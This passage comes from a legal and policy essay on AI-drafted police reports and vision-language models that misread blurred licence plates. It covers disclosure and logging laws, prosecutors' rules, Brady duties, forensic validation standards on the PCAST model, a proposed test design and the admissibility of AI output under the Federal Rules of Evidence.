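The law also provides that an AI draft does not count as the officer's own statement. If an officer corrects "KMR 4271" in the draft to "K?R 4??1" before signing, a defence lawyer can't treat the draft as an earlier statement by the officer that contradicts the report. This removes one honest reason for wanting to delete drafts, the fear that every correction will make the officer look inconsistent.

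Of the items in the minimum record, California's law covers the recording, the raw output and the person responsible. Readers can also find the edits by comparing the first draft with the signed report, but they can't tell who made each one if several people worked on the text. The law's main omissions are the prompt, the model version and the settings. Naming the program as "Draft One" doesn't identify the language model it used, because Axon can replace that model at any time.

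A larger gap affects the robbery example. A legal guide to the California law, *SB 524*, explains that it applies when AI automatically drafts a narrative from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. The frame in the example came from a shop's camera. If an officer asks a VLM about that frame and types "KMR 4271" into a report that a person otherwise wrote, the law probably requires no disclosure and no saved output, because the AI supplied one detail and didn't draft the narrative.

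The head of California's public defender association said in a California Senate press release that she supported the bill because "police narratives become the default truth, even when they contain errors". Her argument applies equally to the plate. A rule that covered any identifier an AI system supplied, whatever the camera, would better address her concern.

EFF expected many more states to regulate or ban AI-written reports in 2026. Some may have done so, but Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) suggests progress was still slow in June. CNA (2026) compares California and Utah with two other early adopters, Texas and Colorado. It describes California's law as the one aimed at AI-assisted police reports and Texas's approach as emphasizing public disclosure and due process.

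### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires systems it classifies as high-risk to record events automatically while they run. Both the provider and the police force using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them for law-enforcement systems until 2 December 2027.

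The most detailed requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. A lawyer could use such a log to reconstruct a face match fairly well.

The Act may give less protection when a VLM describes a getaway car. Its list of high-risk police uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during investigations, but doesn't clearly include reading a plate or drafting a report. A vendor could argue that its tool does only a narrow preparatory task, which the Act can exempt. Six months is also short for a criminal case. If police identify a robbery suspect after seven months, the log might no longer exist.

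The EU's 2016 directive on police data already requires automated systems to log who consulted, altered, disclosed or erased personal data. Those logs help to establish who looked up the owner of KMR 4271 and when, but they don't have to contain the VLM's answer.

### What prosecutors will accept

Prosecutors can set rules faster than legislators because police need prosecutors to file charges. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, became the first in the United States to announce that it wouldn't accept AI-assisted reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). Its memo left open the possibility of accepting them once the technology improves. Criminal Legal News quotes the memo's warning that the "consequences will be devastating" if an officer testifies to an error that AI introduced.

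Prosecutors can enforce a ban on AI-assisted reports only if they can recognize those reports. In the blind experiment described earlier, police supervisors did no better than chance at identifying them. Without a disclosure or a log, the King County office has to rely on officers to admit that they used a forbidden tool.

Other offices have taken softer positions. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that every Draft One report include a disclosure, but police in the city of Campbell started using the tool before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. In Michigan, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has warned police to "be cautious", according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

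A case in Maricopa County, Arizona, shows the limits of disclosing AI use without saving the draft. On 29 October 2026, a state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera for allegedly driving drunk at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper's report included a statement that Truleo's AI had helped generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's own account. Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner, released Quidera, who then missed his next court date. Henderson quotes Fenzel as being "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations.

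A state police representative told ABC News that the force's policy requires troopers to check each draft against body-camera footage and to verify times, names, locations and actions. The trooper may well have done all this, but Fenzel could not tell from the disclosure on the report.

On 10 November, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies a template for future disclosures of AI use. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported on the email after the television station ABC15 obtained it. According to *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026), the template states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity, and that all factual information came from the officer's own investigation. The office admitted that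 it didn't know exactly what judges expected.

The template is unlikely to solve the problem. It repeats much of the trooper's disclosure, which Fenzel had found insufficient. It could also be untrue for some tools. Draft One does more than correct grammar. It writes a full narrative from a recording, and in the Australian test it made a claim that the recording contradicted. An officer who misses such an error and signs the template makes a false statement about the AI as well as the one in the report.

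Two days after the email, police in Gilbert, a town in the same county, arrested Vivian Rodriguez after a domestic disturbance. The officer's report disclosed the use of Draft One. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, mainly because Rodriguez, according to the report, had held a knife but made no specific threats and hadn't moved toward the alleged victim. He did find probable cause for two misdemeanors, but noted that the evidence had limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed.

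These rulings could discourage officers from disclosing that they used AI, since an officer who does so risks losing the case at the first hearing and can avoid that risk by saying nothing. A law that requires disclosure reduces this temptation, but a commissioner would still need more than a disclaimer. Fenzel could answer his question directly from the first draft with the officer's changes marked. For a simple traffic arrest, he could read both versions in a few minutes.

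### The duty to disclose favourable evidence

American prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to share evidence, regardless of state law on AI. The Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that withholding evidence favourable to the defendant violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied the rule to evidence that undermines a witness's credibility. In that case, one prosecutor had promised a key witness that he wouldn't face charges, and a second prosecutor, who didn't know about the promise, let the witness deny it at trial. The Court ordered a new trial.

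Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors must also learn of favourable evidence that the police have, so a prosecutor can't avoid the duty by never asking where KMR 4271 came from. The frame is favourable to the car's owner because it fits 2,599 other plates. Any discarded answers from the VLM are also favourable. Tests showing that the VLM fills in illegible characters would weaken the prosecution's evidence, and false reports the officer had signed earlier could undermine his credibility.

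Courts treat withheld evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. If the plate is the only link between the owner and the robbery, the discarded answers easily meet this test. If police also found the shop's cash in the owner's car, a court might decide that the jury would have convicted anyway. The answers could still help the owner challenge the stop that led to the cash, but courts haven't settled whether *Brady* covers evidence useful only for that purpose.

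The duty is much weaker for evidence that no longer exists. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing from a sexual assault, which ruined samples that might have cleared the defendant, Larry Youngblood. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if police acted in bad faith. In 2000, better DNA testing of the remaining evidence proved Youngblood innocent.

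A defendant who complains about a deleted AI draft would face the same obstacle. Nobody can prove that the draft contained an error, and the officer who closed the window was using the software normally. The defendant could cite Axon's remark about "disclosure headaches" to argue that the deletion was meant to keep material from the defence. But the remark reflects the vendor's motive, while the bad-faith test concerns what the police knew about the evidence. It would be easier to accuse a department of bad faith if it continued to delete drafts after prosecutors or judges had asked for them. A law like California's will protect most defendants better than the Constitution does, because it requires police to keep the draft before anyone knows whether it matters.

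Disclosure can also come too late. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to disclose evidence about witnesses' credibility before a guilty plea. The owner of KMR 4271 could therefore accept a plea deal without learning that the department's own tests had found the VLM unreliable. A notice in the police report would usually reach the owner's lawyer before the plea, in time for the lawyer to ask for the frame.

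## Testing AI descriptions by the standards of forensic science

A police department can disclose its VLM's error rate only if someone has measured it. Crime laboratories had a similar problem a generation ago. Examiners had told juries for decades that a hair, a bullet or a fingerprint came from the defendant, often without knowing how frequently such conclusions were wrong. Scientists have since developed tests for human examiners that need only modest changes to work for a VLM.

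### What went wrong with hair and other comparisons

Congress ordered a study of forensic science in 2005. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently tie evidence to a particular person or source. For many other methods, few validation studies had been published.

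The National Research Council also separated identifying a source from classifying it. An examiner who looks at a hair under a microscope may learn something reliable about the person it came from without being able to identify that person. Similarly, "dark sedan" classifies a vehicle, while the plate number "KMR 4271" identifies it. A VLM could be very good at recognizing dark sedans and still make up plate numbers, so a department needs to test the two tasks separately.

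Testimony about hair comparisons can differ greatly from the evidence. In a 2002 study, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs from earlier cases. Examiners had called the hairs microscopically indistinguishable in 80 of the cases, but in nine of those (11%), the hairs came from different people.

After three men were exonerated, a larger review examined FBI examiners' testimony and laboratory reports. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) gives the early results. Examiners had testified against defendants in 268 of the trials reviewed and made erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). Of the 35 defendants sentenced to death, 33 had faced erroneous testimony, and nine of the 35 had already been executed. The FBI and the Justice Department announced these figures jointly with two defence organizations.

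The 96% refers to trials in which examiners claimed more than the science supported. It doesn't mean that the 257 defendants were innocent, or even that the hairs came from someone else. An officer who writes "plate KMR 4271" when the frame shows K?R 4??1 makes the same kind of mistake, even if the plate number later turns out to be right.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers, set out what a forensic method needs before a court should trust it. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, uses two concepts and matches them to the federal rule on expert testimony.

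Foundational validity means that tests on known samples have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with error rates low enough for its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner reaches the same answer twice, and reproducible if different examiners agree. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method properly in the case at hand and claimed no more than the tests support.

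For the blurred plate, foundational validity would require evidence of how often this VLM misreads or invents characters in night-time footage. Validity as applied would require that the officer used the tested version and procedure on a frame no worse than those in the test. If the smallest characters in the test were 15 pixels high and those in the robbery frame are 9, a good test result doesn't support the VLM's reading of the plate.

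PCAST separates objective methods, whose steps are defined so precisely that they need little judgment, from subjective ones, which depend on an examiner's judgment. Nobody has specified the steps by which a VLM reads a smudge as an M, so it doesn't fit the objective category even though it is software. It makes sense to test it as PCAST would test a human examiner, with a black-box study. Such a study measures how accurate the conclusions are without considering how examiners reached them, according to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department.

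Real cases can't replace such a study, because many errors are never discovered. The former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. PCAST pointed out that this assumes every mistake had been discovered. A vendor would make the same assumption if it called its VLM reliable because nobody has reported an arrest over an invented license plate.

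### The fingerprint study as a model

The best-known black-box study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), tested 169 fingerprint examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair consisted of a latent print, like those found at crime scenes, and a clearer print from a known person. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They picked the non-matching pairs from difficult comparisons in an FBI database of more than 58 million people, so that many of the non-matching prints looked similar.

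Examiners first saw only the latent print and decided whether it was good enough to use. In 23% of the 17,121 decisions, the examiner in effect abstained by answering that the print had no value, and was not shown the second print.

Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints (about 0.1%) and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints. They evidently took much more care to avoid false matches than missed matches, which is the right priority for evidence that can send someone to prison.

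The 4,083 comparisons include some in which the examiner reached no conclusion. PCAST excludes those because prosecutors normally present only conclusive results against a defendant. This raises the estimated error rate from one in about 680 comparisons to one in 604. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one in 306. PCAST also gives an upper limit of one in 18 from another crime laboratory's study, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff). The gap between the two limits is a good reason not to rely on a single test.

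Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later to measure repeatability (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

A newer study also suggests that false matches are rare. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on prints from a larger FBI database. False matches made up 0.2% of the responses to non-matching pairs, or about 0.3% of the conclusive ones, and one examiner made most of them. To and Cuellar (2026) add in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the researchers assigned each examiner 80 non-matching and 20 matching pairs without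 revealing the proportion, so the examiners couldn't work out how many matches to expect.

These studies average the results of many people, whereas a test of one VLM is more like a test of one examiner. If that VLM is unusually error-prone, every department that buys it gets the same high error rate. Human examiners also tend to make different mistakes. No two examiners made the same false match in either study, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught the errors. Running the same VLM twice gives much weaker protection.

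### Objections to PCAST

PCAST accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person or simple mixtures from two people. It also accepted fingerprint analysis, provided its error rates were clearly stated. It rejected bitemark analysis and found only one suitable study of firearms analysis. Prosecutors and the FBI objected strongly.

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, accused the panel of bias. Eric Lander, the scientist who led the working group, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The association complained that the group included no forensic scientists and had invented its own criteria. It also pointed to more than 40 published studies of firearms analysis that the panel had considered inadequate.

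Lander's position was a conflict of interest, and the panel should have included people who do forensic casework, but neither fact changes the results of the studies, which anyone can check. The complaint about the firearms studies is also weaker than it looks, because in many of them the correct gun was always among the choices, so examiners could work by elimination. PCAST (2017), replying to its critics, estimated that this design had made false matches look more than 100 times rarer than they were. A plate test in which every image is legible has a similar flaw.

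The FBI (2016) objected, more persuasively, that PCAST never specified how many studies a method needs. It also said PCAST had overlooked published research that met the criteria. When PCAST asked for those studies, the Justice Department eventually replied that it had none to add.

In January 2021, the Department of Justice rejected the claim that only black-box studies of PCAST's design can establish error rates. According to a summary by Forensic Resources, the department argued that examiners don't measure anything because they compare features by eye and express the result in words. The Innocence Project (2021) asked the department to retract its statement. Meanwhile, researchers continued to test examiners. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports that 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, with false match rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge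 cases.

Much of this argument doesn't matter for license plates, because a car has one correct plate number and anyone can compare the VLM's answer with it, whether or not reading a plate counts as measurement. Testing is also less of a burden, since a VLM can read thousands of test images without taking examiners away from their cases.

PCAST dealt only with evidence in court, not investigations. A police department should still know a VLM's error rate before it sends officers out on a lead, because officers have drawn guns on drivers after a wrong plate alert. A department could cite PCAST's limited scope to argue that leads need no testing, but that scope doesn't reduce the risk to drivers. It could accept a higher error rate for leads than a court should accept for evidence, provided that someone checks the frame.

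### A test for plate descriptions

A useful test starts with cars whose plates the testers know. They could drive or park the cars in front of the kinds of camera that police get footage from, including cheap shop cameras at night. The plates should have random combinations of characters, and the images should be new, so that the model can't have seen them in training.

The testers then vary distance, blur, lighting and compression in steps and report results for each step. Fingerprint researchers already grade images this way. In a study described by the research center CSAFE, software scored prints from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted them into "Good", "Bad" and "Ugly". For license plates, character height in pixels would be a simple first measure.

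Existing collections can supply ideas for this test but can't replace it. For example, Nascimento and colleagues filmed their Brazilian plates only between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., because infrared light spoiled the night images, but the robbery happened at night. They also used software to establish the correct characters, by majority vote over five close images, whereas a police test should use the number on the actual plate.

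The test also needs plates with characters that nobody can read. Testers could cover a character with mud, or blur it until people who don't know the plate can no longer identify it. *Seeing is Believing?* used AI models, including GPT and Qwen models, to check whether damaged characters were still visible, but it also tested models from the same families. A model that wrongly reports seeing a character shouldn't be used to decide whether that character is legible.

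Each answer then falls into one of three groups:

| Outcome | Rule | Example, if only K?R 4??1 is legible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Every legible character is correct and every illegible one is marked | K?R 4??1 |
| Wrong | At least one character is misread or fabricated | KMR 4271 |
| Abstained | No character is wrong, but the model leaves out at least one legible character | K?? 4??1, or no answer |

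The answer KMR 4271 counts as wrong even if it is the car's real plate, because otherwise the test would reward lucky guesses. The testers should also record how many legible characters each partial answer contains, because K?? 4??1 can help an investigation, unlike an empty answer.

Several of PCAST's rules for validation studies apply directly to AI descriptions. The testers should have no stake in the result, choose their method of analysis in advance and publish their data. Separate groups should repeat the test. The vendor shouldn't see the images beforehand. The test must also cover the whole procedure that officers use, including any cropping or enhancement.

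A good result would apply only to the task tested. A model that reads license plates well might still misread the timestamp or describe a logo on a jacket that has none.

### Comparing a bold system with a cautious one

Suppose testers give two systems the same 1,000 images of plates that a careful person can read in full.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 890 | 597 |
| Wrong | 60 | 3 |
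| Abstained | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers | 60/950 = 6.3% | 3/600 = 0.5% |
| Upper limit of that share, at 95% confidence | 7.8% | 1.3% |

A vendor could advertise that System A reads 89% of license plates correctly and System B only 60%. But an officer who already has a reading needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and that chance is about 13 times higher for System A. System B has the lower overall score because it gives no reading for many plates.

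System A also reads 293 more plates correctly and 57 more incorrectly, or roughly one extra error for every five extra correct readings. That might be acceptable if someone compares each plate with the frame before acting on it, but it would be terrible if officers stop cars based on the answer alone.

Part of the difference may come from System B skipping the hardest images. The testers can check this by counting System A's errors on the 600 images that System B answered. If System A got only three or four of those wrong, it reads images about as accurately as System B, and its main fault is answering when it should skip.

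### No errors in 300 trials

Now suppose the testers show System B 300 plates with illegible characters, and it never fills one in. It would be wrong to conclude that it never invents characters. If its true rate of doing so is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

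(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

When a test produces no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. PCAST uses the same reasoning to show that a method with no errors in 100 tests could still be wrong 3% of the time. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 illegible plates with no invented characters. The plates and the conditions must also vary, because 300 frames of one muddy plate amount to little more than one trial.

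The share of illegible plates in real casework matters a great deal. Suppose a department submits 1,000 legible plates and 1,000 illegible ones. System A performs as before on the legible plates but fills in 40% of the illegible ones. System B fills in 1%, the highest rate consistent with its perfect score on 300 plates.

System A: (60 + 400) / (950 + 400) ≈ 34% of full plates are wrong

System B: (3 + 10) / (600 + 10) ≈ 2% of full plates are wrong

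System A's error rate rises from 6% to 34% although the software hasn't changed. A department should therefore estimate what share of its own footage is illegible before it relies on any published error rate. That share will often be high, since officers have little reason to ask a VLM about a plate they can read themselves.

### Why each new version needs a new test

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) argue in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* that foundational validity belongs to a specific, clearly defined method, and that good scores alone don't establish it. They criticize fingerprint research because examiners don't all follow one standard method, so nobody can tell which methods produced the low error rates.

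A VLM's method stays fixed until the vendor replaces the model, which can happen overnight. A new model may read clear plates better and still guess at more of the illegible ones. A newer model isn't always more accurate, either. In the *LP-LLM* tests, an older Qwen model beat a newer one. Changes to the prompt, the image size or the enhancement software can matter as much as a new model.

A department could keep a private set of test images and run it after every change. Retesting takes little effort once the images exist, but small sets can't detect small changes. Suppose the old version of System B got three of its 600 answers wrong and the new version gets six wrong. A system with an unchanged error rate of 0.5% would produce six or more errors about 8% of the time by chance, so the department would need more images before it could attribute the increase to the update.

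It would also need to know when the vendor had updated the model. Buyers could require vendors to announce changes in advance and keep the tested version available. Otherwise, a prosecutor might use a test from March to support a plate reading that a different model produced in June.

### Telling the model which plate to expect

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint to an innocent man, and the authorities detained him. An international review committee found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake. PCAST also cites work by FBI scientists showing that examiners often change the features they marked in a latent print after seeing a print that seems to match.

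Contextual bias occurs when information about a case that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's confession, influences an examiner's conclusion. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that examiners should draw conclusions from the physical evidence and leave others to judge the strength of the overall case. Examiners usually know only what police and prosecutors have told them about the case, which may be incomplete or slanted.

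An officer who prompts a VLM with "Is this plate KMR 4271?" creates the same problem, because the wording of a prompt affects the output. If the output is "yes," the officer may count it as independent support for a suspicion that was already in the prompt.

Suppose that, when asked a neutral question, a VLM outputs KMR 4271 for 80% of blurred frames of that plate and 1% of blurred frames of similar plates. That output is then 80 times as likely if the plate is KMR 4271 as if it is a similar plate. When asked the leading question, the model might answer yes for 95% of the frames of KMR 4271 and 50% of the others. The leading question produces more correct answers for KMR 4271, but a yes is only about twice as likely when the plate is KMR 4271 as when it isn't, so it is very weak evidence.

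These percentages are invented, but testers could easily measure the real ones by showing the model each image in three separate sessions: one with a neutral question, one with the correct plate suggested, and one with a similar but wrong plate suggested. If the wrong suggestion changes many answers, the department should forbid leading questions and treat any past answers to such questions as unreliable.

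### Sequential unmasking

In sequential unmasking, examiners receive information in stages and record their conclusions at each stage before seeing more. A group led by Dan Krane proposed it under that name for DNA evidence in 2008. For fingerprints, PCAST recommends that examiners document the latent print before looking at any known print, and separately document anything they add afterwards. The software in the study by Ulery and colleagues enforced part of this order by showing the latent print first.

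For the blurred plate, an officer who doesn't know of any suspect would look at the frame and write down K?R 4??1. The officer would then give the VLM the same frame with a neutral question and save its answer. Nobody would search the vehicle register or reveal a suspect's plate until both readings were recorded. If somebody later changed a reading, the file would show when, and what that person knew at the time.

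The officer should read the frame before seeing the VLM's answer, because a suggestion can influence a person too.

Some context is legitimate, such as the state's plate format, which applies equally to every car registered there. A suspect's name or plate number doesn't help anyone read the image.

Sequential unmasking keeps the suspicion from influencing the reading, and it provides a human reading that immediately exposes the three invented characters. It doesn't make a VLM more accurate, since a model can fabricate an M without any hint. The procedure also requires few resources. A small department that can't spare a second officer can get much of the benefit by having one officer do the steps in the right order, although an officer who already has a suspect in mind can't forget the suspect's plate.

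### What standards bodies require

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had legal force since October 2023. It requires organizations to validate their methods before using them for the forensic activities it covers, which include processing CCTV footage. A forensic unit that uses a VLM to read plates would probably have to meet this requirement. It is less clear whether the code applies to a detective who pastes a frame into a chatbot, who is probably the most likely to use an untested tool.

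The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, an American group of forensic practitioners and other experts, publishes voluntary guidance on processing images. It advises examiners to preserve the original, work on a copy and record each step so that another examiner can repeat it. This works well for enhancing a blurred plate, but it is less useful for the VLM's reading, because another examiner could repeat every step and get the same invented M.

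The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published broader guidance on AI. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organizations measure a system's performance under conditions similar to those where they will use it. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists confidently stated false content, which it calls "confabulation", among the main risks. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets an acceptable error rate for police use.

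None of these documents contains a specific test for VLM descriptions of footage, though newer guidance may have added one. Their general principles suggest the test described above, but a department has to design and pay for it, and most American departments are too small to do so.

PCAST wanted NIST to evaluate forensic methods and publish the results every year, but not to have the power to regulate those methods. NIST already does something similar for face recognition, running vendors' software on images that the vendors haven't seen. A similar shared test for reading license plates would let a department with ten officers check how often a product invents characters before the department buys it.

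## Admitting AI output as evidence at trial

A VLM's test results matter at trial only if a rule requires the judge to consider them. Suppose the owner of KMR 4271 goes to trial for the robbery. The prosecutor wants to tell the jury that KMR 4271 was the getaway car's plate, but the VLM is the only source for the M, the 2 and the 7. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern federal trials, and most states have modelled their rules on them.

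These rules don't govern investigations. Rule 1101 exempts grand juries, warrant applications, preliminary hearings, bail and sentencing from nearly all of them. Police can follow up a VLM's answer, and a prosecutor can show it to a grand jury, even if no trial judge would admit it. The rules also don't help someone who is jailed but never tried, which is why the plaintiff in *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025) had to sue. St. Louis police had arrested and jailed him largely because of a wrong face match, and the judge let him pursue a claim that the department had failed to train its officers.

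The table applies the main trial rules to two versions of the plate.

| Rule | What the prosecutor needs | Officer's reading, K?R 4??1 | VLM's answer, KMR 4271 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | Some bearing on a fact that matters | Passes | Passes |
| 901 | Enough for a jury to find that the item is what the prosecutor says it is | Passes, with the frame | Passes as a record of what the VLM wrote; uncertain as a reading of the plate |
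| 1002 | The recording itself, to prove what it shows | Passes, with the frame | Fails as a substitute for the frame |
| 701 | A witness's own perception | Usually passes | Fails |
| 702 | A method that is more likely than not reliable | Not needed | Fails |

### Relevance

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The VLM's answer easily meets this test because its four legible characters narrow about 176 million possible plates to 2,600. Even the invented characters might be relevant, since a model trained on many plates may guess slightly better than chance.

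Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The defence has a good argument for exclusion, because the officer's partial reading already gives jurors everything the frame shows. The VLM's version adds three guesses and a false impression of certainty. But the word "substantially" favours admission, and appeals courts rarely overrule a trial judge on such rulings.

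### Authentication and the accuracy of a process

Under Rule 901, the prosecutor needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the prosecutor says it is. If the prosecutor presents the VLM's answer as "the text the software produced on 3 March", the officer who ran the query can confirm that, but this testimony proves nothing about the car. To present the answer as an accurate reading, the prosecutor would probably use Rule 901(b)(9), which allows evidence that describes a process and shows that it produces an accurate result.

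*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little evidence can be enough to admit a device's output. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, a woman suspected that someone was taking her mail. She mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother as a test, and it arrived. She then mailed it to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she couldn't explain how the device worked, but a federal appeals court accepted her testimony.

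An officer could try the same thing with a VLM by photographing his own car and telling the judge that the software read the plate correctly. Karen's trial run was a fair test because the AirTag did the same job both times. A clear photograph of a parked car doesn't test whether a model leaves illegible characters blank. A careful judge would notice the difference, but the rule doesn't require the judge to be personally convinced.

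In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a federal judge in New York was stricter, refusing to admit spreadsheets of intercepted messages without further proof of their accuracy. Prosecutors had offered the spreadsheets in a drug-trafficking case. European police had intercepted the messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network, and defence experts said that AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The prosecutors had only a certificate that the files came from a European storage device, and knew little about how police had captured or decrypted the messages.

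Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, notes that the judge in *Gogic* may have stretched an authentication rule to solve a reliability problem. Another judge might not do the same, so the owner of KMR 4271 can't count on Rule 901 to keep the plate out of evidence.

Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, has proposed abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). Authentication concerns whether an item is what someone claims it is, while the accuracy of a process is a question of reliability, which experts must prove to a higher standard. Capra agrees that the provision is in the wrong place. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines the proposal through court opinions that apply the provision.

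Abolishing the provision without a replacement could cause trouble, because lawyers would need another way to introduce readings from ordinary machines such as a kitchen scale or an AirTag. A narrower solution is to keep the provision, but meeting it would not be enough to admit AI output that substitutes for expert testimony.

### Showing the jury the frame

Rule 1002 protects the owner better. To prove what a recording or photograph shows, a party must normally produce the original, and Rule 1003 generally accepts an exact copy. A VLM's description is neither, so the prosecutor has to show the jury the frame itself, and the jurors will see that the character the report gives as an M is a smudge.

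This protection may not apply if the recording is lost. If the shop's recorder has overwritten the video, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of what it showed, unless the prosecution lost or destroyed the video in bad faith. The rule doesn't rank the substitutes, so it treats an officer's memory and a VLM's description alike. The description must still satisfy the other rules of evidence, but the jury could no longer compare it with the frame.

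Rule 1006 allows a summary of recordings that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, as long as the other side can inspect the originals. Under this rule, a prosecutor could offer a VLM's summary of a month of footage from 20 cameras, and a public defender might need weeks to check it against the footage and find one unsupported sentence.

### An officer who repeats the VLM's answer

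A lay witness can give an opinion under Rule 701 only if it rests on the witness's own perception, helps the jury and doesn't require specialized knowledge. An officer who has studied the frame may say that he sees K?R 4??1, although a judge might decide that jurors can read the plate themselves. He can't testify that the plate is KMR 4271 based on the VLM's output, since he perceived that reading only as text on a screen.

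A harder case is an officer who looks at the smudge after reading the VLM's answer and honestly believes he sees an M. Rule 701 would probably let him testify to that. The defence could ask what he wrote down before he saw the answer, which is another reason to record the human reading first.

### Expert testimony under Daubert and Frye

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses and sets a higher standard. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

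In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that can help a judge decide whether a method is reliable: whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The questions about testing and error rate overlap with foundational validity.

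Suppose a video analyst uses the VLM and plans to testify that the plate is KMR 4271. The testimony fails the "sufficient facts or data" requirement before the judge considers the method, because a frame that fits 2,600 plates doesn't contain enough information to pick one. A clearer frame might contain enough.

A good test result wouldn't make the answer reliable either. The cautious System B in the earlier example got only about 2% of its full plates wrong, but that figure covers legible and illegible plates together. Once careful people agree that the frame shows only four characters, any full plate the system produces from it is an error. The analyst could still testify that the frame shows K?R 4??1 and say how many plates fit that pattern.

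Legal scholars disagree about whether a system that nobody can fully explain could ever satisfy Rule 702. In an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpts, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that a judge must be able to trace how a system reached its conclusion, and that the hidden layers of a neural network prevent this. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney respond that good independent testing can replace an explanation. They borrow a question from two AI textbook authors, who ask whether you would rather board an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no explanation.

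Feigenson and Carney have the better argument about license plates, since anyone can check a reading against the real plate. Their standard is also demanding. They wrote in 2025 that nobody appeared to have published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

Several states, including New York and Washington, use an older standard from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. Forensic video analysts don't generally accept a VLM's guess at an illegible character, so KMR 4271 would fail this test too. *Frye* is a cruder test than *Daubert* because a field can accept a bad method for decades, as hair examiners did, while a well-tested new method is inadmissible until the field accepts it.

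### What courts have decided so far

The ruling closest to the blurred license plate example is *State v. Puloka* (2024), from King County, Washington. Joshua Puloka was charged with killing three people in a shooting outside a bar. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. The editor had no forensic training and didn't know what videos the software's makers had used to train it. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original.

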